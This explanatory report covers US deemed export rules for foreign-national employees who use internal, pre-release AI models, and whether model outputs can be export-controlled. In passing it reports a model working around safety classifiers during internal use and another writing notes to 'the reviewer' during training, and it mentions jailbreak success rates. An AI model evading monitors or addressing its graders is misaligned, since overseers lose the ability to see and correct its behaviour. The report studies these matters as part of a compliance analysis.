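# Deemed export risk when foreign national employees use internal, pre-release AI models

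## What is a deemed export, and how does the rule reach staff at an AI lab?

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. US law treats the release as an export to that person's country. Chip makers, defense contractors, aerospace firms and research universities have worked under the rule for decades.

AI labs employ many people from abroad and let staff use models before the public can, often in versions that are more capable and have weaker safeguards (the refusal training, output filters and monitoring that limit what a model will give its user). Such a model may answer a foreign employee's question with information that the lab would need a license to share. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and, for a little over two weeks, required a license for foreign persons to access two models from the AI company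 Anthropic, regardless of what the models produced.

### The two sets of regulations

Most US export law is in two sets of regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control civilian items with possible military uses and many purely commercial goods. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control defense articles (chiefly weapons and other military equipment) and the technical data about them. The EAR do not apply to anything the ITAR control exclusively, so an exporter first has to work out which agency is in charge. Sometimes it is a different agency, such as the Department of Energy, which has its own rules for technology used to produce special nuclear materials.

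Each set of regulations has a list of the items it controls. The EAR's is the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, numbered from 0 (nuclear materials) to 9 (propulsion and space vehicles). Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which identifies the controls that apply. For example, ECCN 5E002 covers encryption technology. The 5 stands for telecommunications and information security, and the E for technology rather than equipment, materials or software. Each entry also gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter looks up the destination and those reasons in a table called the Country Chart to see whether a license is needed.

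A license is the agency's authorization for a particular export. The EAR also contain license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a license if certain conditions are met.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part 734 of the EAR, uses "subject to the EAR" to mean only that BIS has jurisdiction over an item, so an item can be subject to the EAR and need no license. Items under BIS's jurisdiction that are not on the Commerce Control List are labeled EAR99, and exporters can usually send them without a license unless the destination, recipient or intended use is prohibited. Some information is not subject to the EAR, including published information, the results of fundamental research, the contents of open patents and what a university teaches in a catalog course.

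The ITAR's list is the US Munitions List, which is in part 121 of the regulations (eCFR, *General Policies and Processes*). It covers hardware and technical data, which is, in short, information required to design, develop, produce or operate a defense article. Destination matters less under the ITAR, because an exporter of technical data needs DDTC's approval even for a friendly country unless an exemption applies.

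### What counts as a release

Section 734.13 of the EAR contains the deemed export rule. As of April 2026, an export includes releasing or otherwise transferring "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Source code is the form of a program that programmers write and read. The rule expressly excludes object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "technology" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for certain related stages such as installation and repair. The term covers the knowledge of how to build a machine, but not the machine itself. The information can take any form, including blueprints, formulae, manuals, spoken explanations and whatever a person can learn by looking at an object.

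Under section 734.15, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item, visually or otherwise, in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives the technology or code in a spoken or written exchange. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for the university's researchers, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as everyday examples.

Suppose an engineer from India works in Ohio on an H-1B visa, a temporary visa for skilled workers. Her manager puts a drawing of a turbine blade on the meeting-room screen, with details that a factory would need to make the blade. The company has classified the drawing under ECCN 9E003, an entry for engine technology. Once she can read those details, the company has released technology to her, and the EAR treat this as an export to India, even if she keeps no copy and has no plan to travel. The company has broken the law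 if that technology needs a license for India and the company had neither a license nor a valid exception. The same rules would apply if the manager had described the details aloud. If she had only walked past a finished blade in a display case, there would probably be no release, because the outside of a part seldom reveals how to make it.

Under section 734.15, a person who uses "access information", such as a password or decryption key, to cause a release of technology needs the same authorization as for exporting it, even if they release it to themselves. The two sets of regulations have different rules for giving someone a password. The EAR require authorization if the giver knows that an unauthorized release would result, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The ITAR, in the September 2026 copy held by the legal database Lexaris, require authorization if the password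 can give a foreign person access to unencrypted technical data, with no mention of what the giver knew. Under both sets, being able to reach a file in encrypted form is not a release if the encryption meets the prescribed standard.

### Who is a foreign person

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a foreign person, in the case of individuals, as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder) or a "protected individual" under 8 U.S.C. 1324b(a)(3). Protected individuals include people whom the United States has admitted as refugees or granted asylum. Transferring technology inside the United States to someone in any of these groups is not an export. Someone with only a pending asylum claim, and no other qualifying status, is still a foreign person.

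This group is smaller than the everyday phrase "foreign national" suggests. The EAR treat "foreign person" and "foreign national" as synonyms, so a company that reads "foreign national" in the ordinary way may restrict green-card holders whom the rule does not cover. The rule also does not cover a Chinese-born researcher with US citizenship. Most of the people it covers are on temporary visas. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026), a law firm's note to employers, lists the H-1B, L-1, O-1, TN and J-1 categories and foreign students on post-study work permission. The definition also includes foreign governments and companies organized abroad, which matters when a lab invites outside testers.

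The ITAR wording is clumsier. Section 120.63 describes a foreign person as someone who is not a permanent resident "or who is not" a protected individual, which, read literally, would include a refugee who has no green card yet. But the ITAR definition of a US person includes anyone who meets either description, and BIS states that its own term means the same as the ITAR's. The sensible reading is that both regulations exclude the same people.

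### Which country the export goes to

Under the EAR, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* describe a general policy that the last status obtained governs. So a release to an Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Germany counts as an export to Germany.

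The ITAR are broader. Section 120.50 treats the release as an export to every country in which the person "has held or holds citizenship" or holds permanent residency. The rule therefore counts citizenships the person has given up, but not former permanent residencies.

Applied to people who might share an office in San Francisco, the tests give the following results.

| Employee | Foreign person? | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
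|---|---|---|---|
| Born in China, now a US citizen | No | None | None |
| Indian citizen with a US green card | No | None | None |
| Iranian citizen with a grant of asylum | No | None | None |
| Indian citizen on an H-1B visa | Yes | India | India |
| Indian citizen, later a permanent resident of Germany, on an O-1 visa | Yes | Germany | India and Germany |
| Former Chinese citizen, now a Canadian citizen, on a TN visa | Yes | Canada | China and Canada |

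Labs are most likely to get the last row wrong. For a civilian technology, the lab checks the license requirements for Canada, which are comparatively few. For technical data about a weapon, it must also consider China, and the policy under the ITAR is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals.

In February 2022, the State Department proposed counting only a person's current citizenships and residencies, so that a former citizenship would not automatically turn a release into an export to that country (*International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2022). This was partly to give people who had changed nationality a better chance of working on ITAR projects. The September 2026 text at Lexaris still counts former citizenships, so labs have to ask about past citizenships as well as present ones.

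Offices abroad fall under related rules. If a lab sends controlled technology from California to its London office, that is an ordinary export to the United Kingdom, even when the recipient is a US citizen. If the London office then shows it to a colleague from a third country, that is a deemed reexport under the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* gives the example of a firm in country A that shares technology with an employee from country B and must obtain any license it would need to send the technology to country B. Section 734.20 removes that requirement in several situations, including some releases to permanent employees who are nationals only of close partner countries.

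### What staff at a lab can touch

The turbine drawing is a simple case because the company made it, classified it and knows where it is. What an AI lab holds is more varied. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article in the online national security law journal Just Security, identifies a heightened risk when foreign employees can access powerful unreleased models, model weights, source code and evaluation workflows. These items raise rather different legal problems.

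The most familiar case is source code, which the deemed export rule names explicitly. Engineers at a lab read and write it all day, including training code, the software that serves models to users, and internal tools. Code that the lab has published is generally outside the EAR, and whether proprietary code needs a license depends on its classification and the employee's country. Encryption source code is an exception. Section 734.17 gives it a separate definition of export, under which a transfer inside the United States counts only if it goes to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate. Showing encryption source code to a foreign colleague in the office is therefore not a deemed export, although explaining controlled encryption technology to the same colleague can be.

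Far fewer people can copy model weights, the trained numerical parameters that, with the model's code, are enough to run it. Weights fit the deemed export rule badly. They resemble object code, which the rule leaves out, in that nobody learns how to build anything by reading them. Yet someone who takes them has the working model without paying to train it. The definition of technology mentions "models", next to diagrams and formulae, as a form that information can take. In that list, the word most naturally means mock-ups or mathematical models, and using it to justify a control on AI systems would be a stretch.

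Training methods are closer to the drawing. They are know-how, such as how the lab prepares its data, which settings keep a long training run stable, and what it tried that failed. Colleagues share much of it in conversation and internal documents, the channels that section 734.15 describes. Upadhyay warns that access to "certain AI model training parameters" may require prior government authorization. But her note cites no ECCN for such parameters, and a license is required only if a control covers both the information and the employee's country. Her warning is better read as a reason to classify the know-how than as evidence that it is controlled.

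The rule could also reach staff through the internal model itself, which most of them use as a chat window or coding assistant. This route could affect the most people, since employees who never see the weights or training code may still use the assistant every day. The comparison with a filing cabinet fails here because a company can mark sensitive stored drawings in advance, but not answers the model has yet to generate. The person asking may also not expect the answer to contain anything sensitive.

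Evaluations make such answers more likely because evaluators are often trying to elicit them. Before release, labs test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with cyberattacks. Just Security observes that such a test could release controlled information to whoever runs it. A summary saying that the model passed six of ten tests reveals little about how to make anything, but the full transcripts may contain the details the evaluators sought. An employee who only reviews transcripts might therefore receive more controlled information than one who uses the model for ordinary work.

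A lab that gives a foreign employee an account on an internal model faces two separate legal questions. The first is whether a particular output contains technology or technical data that needs a license for that person's country or countries. The second is whether access to the model is itself an export, even before anyone types a prompt. An employee who uses an unreleased model to tidy up emails has received nothing that needs a license if only outputs matter, but if access is the export, as under the June 2026 directive, the lab needed a license before she logged in.

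## Can an answer from an AI model be export-controlled?

The employee who tidies up her emails with an unreleased model would be in a different legal position if she asked it how to make a radar component and got a good answer. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, two former State Department lawyers now at the Law Reform Institute, argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that existing law plainly covers such an answer. The EAR define "technology", and the ITAR define "technical data", by what someone needs the information for. Neither definition mentions the information's source, so the legal test is the same whether an engineer wrote it, someone copied it from a blueprint, or a model composed it on request. They also think this is sensible policy, since a detailed schematic for a missile guidance system is equally dangerous whether it appears in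 a chat window or a leaked file.

Others have reached similar views. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) wrote more tentatively in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the EAR definition of technology "arguably" includes model outputs. A practitioner's article, JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, applies the same principle to training data under the ITAR, where a dataset's classification depends on its content, not its file type.

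When Khawam and Schnabel wrote, neither BIS nor DDTC had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs, so their argument rests on the wording of the regulations. That wording supports them, but it establishes only that a lab cannot defend itself by pointing out that a machine wrote the answer. Whether an answer needs a license still depends on its content, and a great many answers will not need one.

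If an answer qualifies as technology, the lab has almost certainly released it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that each output reaches the user who asked for it. She reads it on her screen, much as the engineer in Ohio read the turbine drawing.

Models usually write programs as source code. The deemed export rule covers source code, and the EAR classify it as software, under separate entries on the Commerce Control List. Under the ITAR, software directly related to a defense article is technical data.

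### Which information the EAR control

Someone classifying an answer under the EAR starts with the item it would help make or use. If the answer explains how to build a pump, she first checks whether the US Munitions List describes that pump, because the ITAR would then apply. If it does not, she looks for the pump on the Commerce Control List. A civilian pump on neither list is EAR99, and information about making it normally is too, so the review of many engineering answers ends at this step.

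She has to be precise about which item the answer concerns. Some parts for military aircraft fall under the EAR even though the finished aircraft is on the Munitions List. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives an example of such a component and classifies the technology required to make it under ECCN 9E610, an EAR entry, rather than under the ITAR with the aircraft.

Whether an answer is controlled also depends on the stage of work it concerns. Technology entries on the list specify stages such as development, production or use. "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. If an entry names only some of those six activities, it covers only those. A model's advice on running a controlled machine may therefore need no license even if its advice on building the machine would.

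The word "required" then narrows the control a good deal further. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines required technology as only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". It illustrates this with an imaginary product X, which the list controls if it operates at 400 MHz or above. A manufacturer with technologies A, B and C can make a version that reaches 399 MHz at most. Adding D and E takes the product to 400 MHz or higher. The classifier in effect does a subtraction:

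{A, B, C, D, E} − {A, B, C} = {D, E}

Only D and E are "required" for the controlled product, so that control does not cover A, B and C, even though the manufacturer also uses them.

This definition excludes much of what a model might produce. An answer could be long, expert and very useful to someone building product X, and still contain only A, B and C. But a two-line answer containing only D would meet the definition, even if it didn't give the recipient everything needed to build X. Under the definition, different products may also share the same required technology, so an employee who asks about a harmless product could receive D without knowing what else it is for.

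The subtraction is harder for entries with no numerical threshold. ECCN 9A610.a, for example, covers military aircraft that the Munitions List does not name, which are distinguished by being specially designed for military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use", however insignificant, so a minor detail could qualify that would be irrelevant under an entry with a performance threshold.

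The meaning of "peculiarly responsible" is unclear. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2015), a proposed rule, would have added a definition. In the regulations as of August 2026, a note on a different term, "specially designed", uses the same phrase and partly clarifies it. The note describes a "direct and proximate causal relationship" that is central or special to the controlled function, and gives a garage door opener as an example. The opener's electrical signal could in principle trigger an explosive charge, but its range and encoding are too ordinary to make it a controlled firing device. By analogy, a model's explanation of how remote controls work does not become controlled technology just because a bomb maker might find it useful.

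AI answers may also be wrong, which is seldom a problem with a company's own production drawings. Information that would produce a failed component is not, on a literal reading, responsible for achieving any level of performance. A lab should not rely much on this argument, because an answer with one bad step in ten still contains nine good ones, and the lab often cannot tell which steps are wrong without building the component. If an answer looks competent and concerns a controlled item, it is prudent to classify it as though it works.

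### Which information the ITAR control

eCFR's *Technical data* defines the term to include information required for the design, development, production, manufacture, assembly, operation, repair, testing, maintenance or modification of a defense article. Any one of these purposes is enough, so instructions for operating a weapon can qualify even if they don't explain how to make it. eCFR's *Development, production, and related terms; Basic and applied research* defines development to include all stages before serial production, such as design research and design concepts, so a model's proposal for a component that nobody has built could be technical data.

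The definition of technical data also uses the word "required", but it does not include the EAR's "peculiarly responsible" wording or the 400 MHz example. The classifier therefore has less room to exclude information that also applies to uncontrolled items. If an answer gives a non-public step for manufacturing a missile part, she may have to treat it as technical data even if manufacturers use the same step for ordinary parts.

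The ITAR exclude harmless material mainly by its subject and level of detail. Technical data does not include general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, basic marketing information about what a defense article is for, or general descriptions of the system. An answer explaining that a seeker finds the target and steers the missile toward it would be a general description, but detailed instructions for making the seeker would not. A chat assistant makes it easy to move from the first kind of answer to the second through follow-up questions that each add a little more detail, and it is hard to say which reply first contains technical data.

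### The Law Reform Institute's test

Khawam and Schnabel report a test of whether models produce such information. The Law Reform Institute worked with an ITAR expert who had done commodity jurisdiction analyses for DDTC, which determine whether an item falls under the ITAR. The testers asked publicly available frontier models from four leading US developers questions covering several categories of the US Munitions List. They asked directly, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Every model produced information that would likely count as technical data in at least one category.

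The result shows that the problem exists, but gives little indication of how common it is. A model that gave one qualifying answer and failed on every other question would satisfy "at least one category", and the article does not report how many questions the testers asked or how many answers qualified. Khawam and Schnabel call the exercise a proof of concept, not a comprehensive benchmark. They withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the ITAR. That is a fair reason, but outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge whether the categories were easy without knowing what they were.

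No one manufactured the items to check that the answers were accurate. An expert in classification can recognize that an answer purports to give a production method for a listed article, but can't necessarily tell from reading it whether the method would work. The word "likely" is also important, because this was one expert's assessment and not a ruling by DDTC. The Institute ran the test itself, and its staff are urging the agencies to act.

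Still, Khawam and Schnabel asked plain questions, which made the test easier for the safeguards to pass. They expect a determined user to extract much more, and they cite research in which professional testers got past models' defenses more than 70 percent of the time. Foreign national employees may not need to try so hard, because the internal versions they use often have weaker safeguards.

The Institute tested for ITAR data only. The closest evidence for the EAR is in biology. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their advanced models often exceeded human experts in biological knowledge. The EAR control proprietary information about producing certain pathogens and toxins, such as Nipah virus and ricin. However, a model can beat experts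 on a set of questions without producing controlled technology, and much of what biologists know is in textbooks.

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that an evaluator's prompts can also contain controlled biological information, as can reports on what a model was able to do. A foreign colleague who reads the test questions might receive controlled technology even if the model refused to answer any of them. In October 2025, OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorizations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

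### When the information is already public

Many answers that pass the tests above will still need no license, because the same information is already public. Models learn largely from public text, and Khawam and Schnabel concede that many outputs will reproduce it.

The EAR broadly excludes "published" information, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines as information that has been made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. This includes information available in open libraries, on public websites, or through subscriptions open to anyone, so a paywalled journal can qualify. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* notes that some encryption software can remain subject to the EAR after publication, though sharing its source code inside a US office is normally not a deemed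 export.

The ITAR equivalent, "public domain", depends more on how the information became public. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* lists channels that include public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Public release in any other form counts only if the responsible government agency approved it first. Suppose an engineer posts a production detail for a missile part on his personal website, where anyone can read it, without government approval, and a model later repeats it to a foreign employee. The detail would be published under the EAR's definition, but it may still be technical data under the ITAR.

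The origin of the training data can matter for the same reason. Developers may train on private datasets as well as public ones, and JD Supra warns that a dataset derived from controlled defense systems may be technical data. If a model reproduces part of such a dataset, the exclusions for public information don't cover that output.

A model's private reply does not publish the information it contains. Khawam and Schnabel make this point about public chatbots, whose answers each go to one person, and it applies even more clearly to a model that only a lab's staff can use. This matters only for information that is not public elsewhere. A passage from a published paper is still published when the model repeats it in a private reply.

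### When the model puts public facts together

The difficult case is an answer that is derived from public information but is not itself public. A model might take one fact from a patent, another from a journal and a third from a manufacturer's website, and work out a production process that no source describes. Khawam and Schnabel argue that this process can be new controlled information. The exclusions for public information would not cover it, because nobody has made the process public. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same point about biology, even for a model trained entirely on public datasets.

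Two details in the regulations favor this reading. Under a note to the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of technology, modifying an existing design creates a new item, and the technology for the modified design is technology for that new item, so publishing the old design would not obviously cover the changes. The older rules also required actual availability. A question and answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) concerns sending abroad an unpublished thesis on controlled technology, kept at the university that awarded the degree. If the thesis was not readily available in the library, for instance on open shelves with a catalog entry, it was not "publicly available". A process that exists only as scattered facts would presumably fail the same test, since even a thesis kept at a university could fail it.

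A reasonable objection is that if combining public facts were enough to lose the exclusion, an engineer who summarized the open literature for a foreign colleague might need a license, which would surprise most researchers. Much apparent synthesis is also only paraphrase, or the application of principles that any engineering student learns. A model that converts the units in a published table or explains two papers side by side has hardly created new technology.

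But the objection does not apply in every case, because people also create controlled information from public facts. A designer at a defense contractor may use textbooks and published measurements to produce a guidance system design that is certainly technical data. Whether an answer is controlled depends on how much the combination adds. For the EAR, one workable approach is to repeat the subtraction from the 400 MHz example, removing everything in the answer that is already public, along with the obvious implications of that material. The answer probably falls outside the exclusion if what remains is a choice or value that gets the item over the controlled threshold, and probably falls within it if only wording and arrangement remain. Neither agency has endorsed this method, but it fits the definitions better than treating all synthesis as new or all of it as public.

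Applying it would take a lot of work. A model's answer may come without sources, so someone would have to search for a match, and failing to find one would not prove that none exists. Khawam and Schnabel estimate that a classification typically takes hours of expert analysis. An answer that links to its sources is much easier to clear, at least for the parts that the sources actually support.

### Fundamental research

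An AI lab might also rely on the EAR's exclusion for research. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* limits this exclusion to results that are "intended to be published". The exclusion does not cover controlled technology that someone supplies to the researchers as an input.

A lab could rely on the fundamental research exclusion for some outputs. If an employee uses a model to work out a proof for a paper that the lab means to publish in full, the model's suggestions arguably arise during fundamental research. With safety evaluations, however, labs often publish a summary of the results and withhold the sensitive transcripts, which shows that they do not intend to publish that material. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that confidential test results generally would not qualify for the public exclusions. Withholding the transcripts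 is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it makes them harder to share with foreign colleagues.

The ITAR version of the fundamental research exclusion helps a company even less. Berkeley Lab describes it as covering fundamental research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. An AI lab is not such an institution, though a university partner might be.

### A worked example

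Suppose an Indian citizen on an H-1B visa tests engineering skills at a lab in San Francisco. She asks an internal model to design a microwave amplifier for a satellite ground station, a device that strengthens high-frequency radio signals. The reply has four parts:

- an explanation of how amplifiers work
- a summary of a design from an engineer's personal website
- routine assembly steps that the classifier cannot find in any public source
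- a new combination of published techniques that would raise the amplifier's power.

The classifier first asks whether the amplifier is a defense article. It is a civilian design, and she finds that the Munitions List does not describe it, so she turns to the EAR. ECCN 3A001 covers certain microwave amplifiers according to their frequency and power. The design in the reply would exceed one of the thresholds, so the amplifier is a controlled item. ECCN 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing such amplifiers, and the reply concerns both.

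She then assesses each part separately. The explanation is textbook material and is not peculiarly responsible for the extra power. The website summary contains published information. The assembly steps are not public, but makers of weaker amplifiers also use them, so the steps are not "required" technology under 3E001, although a less restrictive entry may cover them. The new combination of techniques takes the amplifier past the threshold. Each technique is public, but she finds no source that puts them together or makes the combination obvious.

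She cannot be sure the design works, since nobody has built it, but she treats it as sound because an engineer on her team finds it plausible. The research exclusion does not apply, because the lab plans to keep the transcript confidential. She concludes that the fourth part is probably controlled technology, and that the lab has already released it to the employee who read it. She would then check the reasons for control against India's entry on the Country Chart, and look for a license exception.

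The result changes if the amplifier is for a fighter aircraft's radar and the Munitions List does describe it.

| Part of the reply | Civilian amplifier, under the EAR | Military amplifier, under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| How amplifiers work | Not controlled | Not technical data, as a general principle |
| Summary of a design from a personal website | Published | Possibly technical data, unless the design became public through an approved channel |
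| Routine assembly steps with no public source | Not "required" under 3E001 | Possibly technical data |
| New combination that raises the power | Probably controlled technology | Probably technical data |

The website summary is the example a lab is most likely to misjudge. The employee could have found the same page with a search engine, so a reviewer who checks only whether the information is online would clear it.

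## Why do internal models carry more risk than public ones?

A foreign employee gets controlled information from a model only if she asks a question whose full answer would be controlled, the model can answer it, and no safeguard blocks the answer. Khawam and Schnabel warn in Just Security that an internal model may be more capable than the public one and may lack the safeguards that the lab adds before release. A more capable model can answer more of her questions correctly and in detail, and more of those answers reach her when there are fewer safeguards to block them.

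The two causes multiply. As a rough model:

controlled answers = sensitive questions × share the model can answer × share the safeguards let through

As a hypothetical example, suppose staff ask 1,000 sensitive questions. A public model can answer 100 of them, but its filters block 90% of those answers, so staff receive 10 controlled answers. Without the filters, they would receive 100. A stronger model that can answer 300 of the questions would give staff 30 controlled answers with the same filters and 300 without them.

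Filters make a difference only in the subjects they target. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the pair's tests and safeguards, lists new filters on Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and frontier AI development, but none for radar or jet engines. The Law Reform Institute obtained likely technical data from public models just by asking, so an employee with a radar question may get much the same answer whether or not the filters are on. The internal model's greater capability is probably the larger risk in her case, though the missing filters may matter more when a colleague asks about pathogens.

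### From training to release

A lab first trains a model on a huge body of text. The resulting raw model continues text instead of answering questions, and the lab has not yet trained it to refuse anything. It is awkward to use, but a skilled researcher can get information out of it. Further training turns it into an assistant, and the lab saves partly trained versions, or snapshots, along the way.

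Labs also make "helpful-only" versions for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes such a version as having no safeguards. Testers need it because refusals would hide what the model can do. Even so, Anthropic saw the helpful-only model refuse, or do worse than it could, on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks.

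Staff across the company may then use a more finished version for ordinary work. Anthropic reports "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before release, which suggests that many people had access, though it gives no number. Some internal use evidently has safety classifiers, the programs that check what goes in and out of a model, because Anthropic caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around them while monitoring its staff's use.

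Employees can end up with weaker protection than the lab intends. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes controls the company was building to stop employees "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". Those mitigations mainly stop AI agents from escaping their test environments and do not withhold weapons knowledge, but an export compliance officer would still want to know that staff can choose a less protected setup by mistake.

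The lab adds the public filters at release. When one of Fable 5's new filters detects a restricted subject in the chat apps, it sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. When a filter detects a restricted subject in a request from a developer's own software, the developer gets a refusal by default.

Public evidence mostly shows only the minimum length of internal use. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published in February, describes running an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company announced a mathematical result in May that it had found while evaluating an unreleased model. On August 1, the blogger Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI on its use of "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". OpenAI began rolling out Astra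 on September 3, so it had used the model internally for at least a month. Mathematical proofs will seldom be controlled technology, but these examples show labs using unreleased models for expert work.

Some models never reach the public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's description of it as "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5 as of July 15. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), gives a wider gap on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 led by only 1.5 points, or about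 a month of progress.

Those scores measure usefulness to an AI company, and a model can improve at AI research without improving at missile design. But The Next Web also reports that Model 2 has not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Staff may therefore be using a model whose knowledge of sensitive subjects Anthropic has tested less thoroughly than it would before a public release.

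### What the models can do without safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so comparing them shows the effect of safeguards alone. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because its filters route most such requests to that model. Mythos 5 therefore gives users much more help with cyberattacks than Fable 5 does.

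Anthropic gave chemistry and biology experts an early helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5. Chemists rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas, including following synthesis procedures and correcting known failures. These tasks are closer to export-controlled subject matter than most benchmarks are, because the EAR's technology entries often cover production. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged, with less confidence than for earlier models, that Mythos 5 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.

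Another exercise tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The samples are tiny, but both results suggest that an employee could get detailed technical information well outside her own field.

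None of these results is a legal classification. In the September tests, experts scored the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). A high score means that the help was useful, not that it was unpublished or "required" for a controlled item. Acquisition planning, another area in which chemists rated Mythos 5 highly, might greatly help an attacker without including any information on how to produce a listed chemical. Conversely, a plan might get a low score because most of it is unworkable, yet contain one unpublished production step that the EAR control.

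The weaknesses testers found also make it hard to estimate how much of the output is controlled. In chemistry, Mythos 5 had difficulty going beyond the published literature on threats without specialized prompting, so much of what it produced may have been public. It also presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones. Someone would have to classify the transcripts to find out whether testers received controlled technology.

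### Coders, researchers and evaluators

A foreign national employee who uses an internal model as a coding assistant may send it many prompts a day, nearly all about software. Most of the replies are source code for the lab's own products. If that code requires a license for her country, the problem existed before she had the assistant. The new exposure comes from tasks that involve a sensitive subject without appearing to. Anthropic's examples of internal use of Mythos 5 include a product engineer adding an option to coding tools, and the translation of safety evaluation prompts. Adding the option is harmless, but translating the prompts could expose an employee to controlled biological information if the prompts contained any, even though she thought of it as a language task.

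A researcher who trains the model works with earlier versions, which may refuse few requests or none. She may also read answers to questions she did not write, because researchers have to examine output from many kinds of task to find unwanted habits. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, an earlier model then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, so the company discarded three days of training. Most of the output will be ordinary, but if the training includes chemistry or biology problems, the researcher may see detailed answers in those fields.

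The evaluator has the greatest exposure per question because she tries to elicit dangerous answers, often from a version with reduced safeguards. For the September card, Anthropic asked its own STEM Fellows to help with this testing for the first time. They tried to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed substantially to the designs, though reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the protocols. The fellows found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that drew out useful information. A trained chemist may therefore receive more controlled technology from the same model than a coder would.

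The risk also depends on the subject of the test. Nuclear questions may fall under the Department of Energy's rules as well as the EAR. Cyber evaluators often receive source code, and they run their tests many thousands of times, as Anthropic notes. With that many runs, a lab would have to choose which outputs to classify first.

### Is there a public case of a controlled release to lab staff?

Khawam and Schnabel write only that violations "could occur" when foreign employees use internal models, and describe no actual case. An incident at Anthropic offers some evidence about who receives sensitive answers, but not about whether those answers were export-controlled.

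The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with a model and rate its answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review.

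Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people test the model by trying to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful were potentially dual-use.

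About 95 percent of the flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teamers, which fits the expectation that testers receive the most sensitive material. But Anthropic was looking for biological harm and did not classify anything under the EAR or the ITAR, and The Next Web's account does not give the nationalities of the people who read the answers. Some of the transcripts may have contained information that needed a license, but a search for dangerous content could not have settled that. The incident is therefore not a documented deemed export violation, though one may have occurred.

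### Can export rules make biosecurity testing worse?

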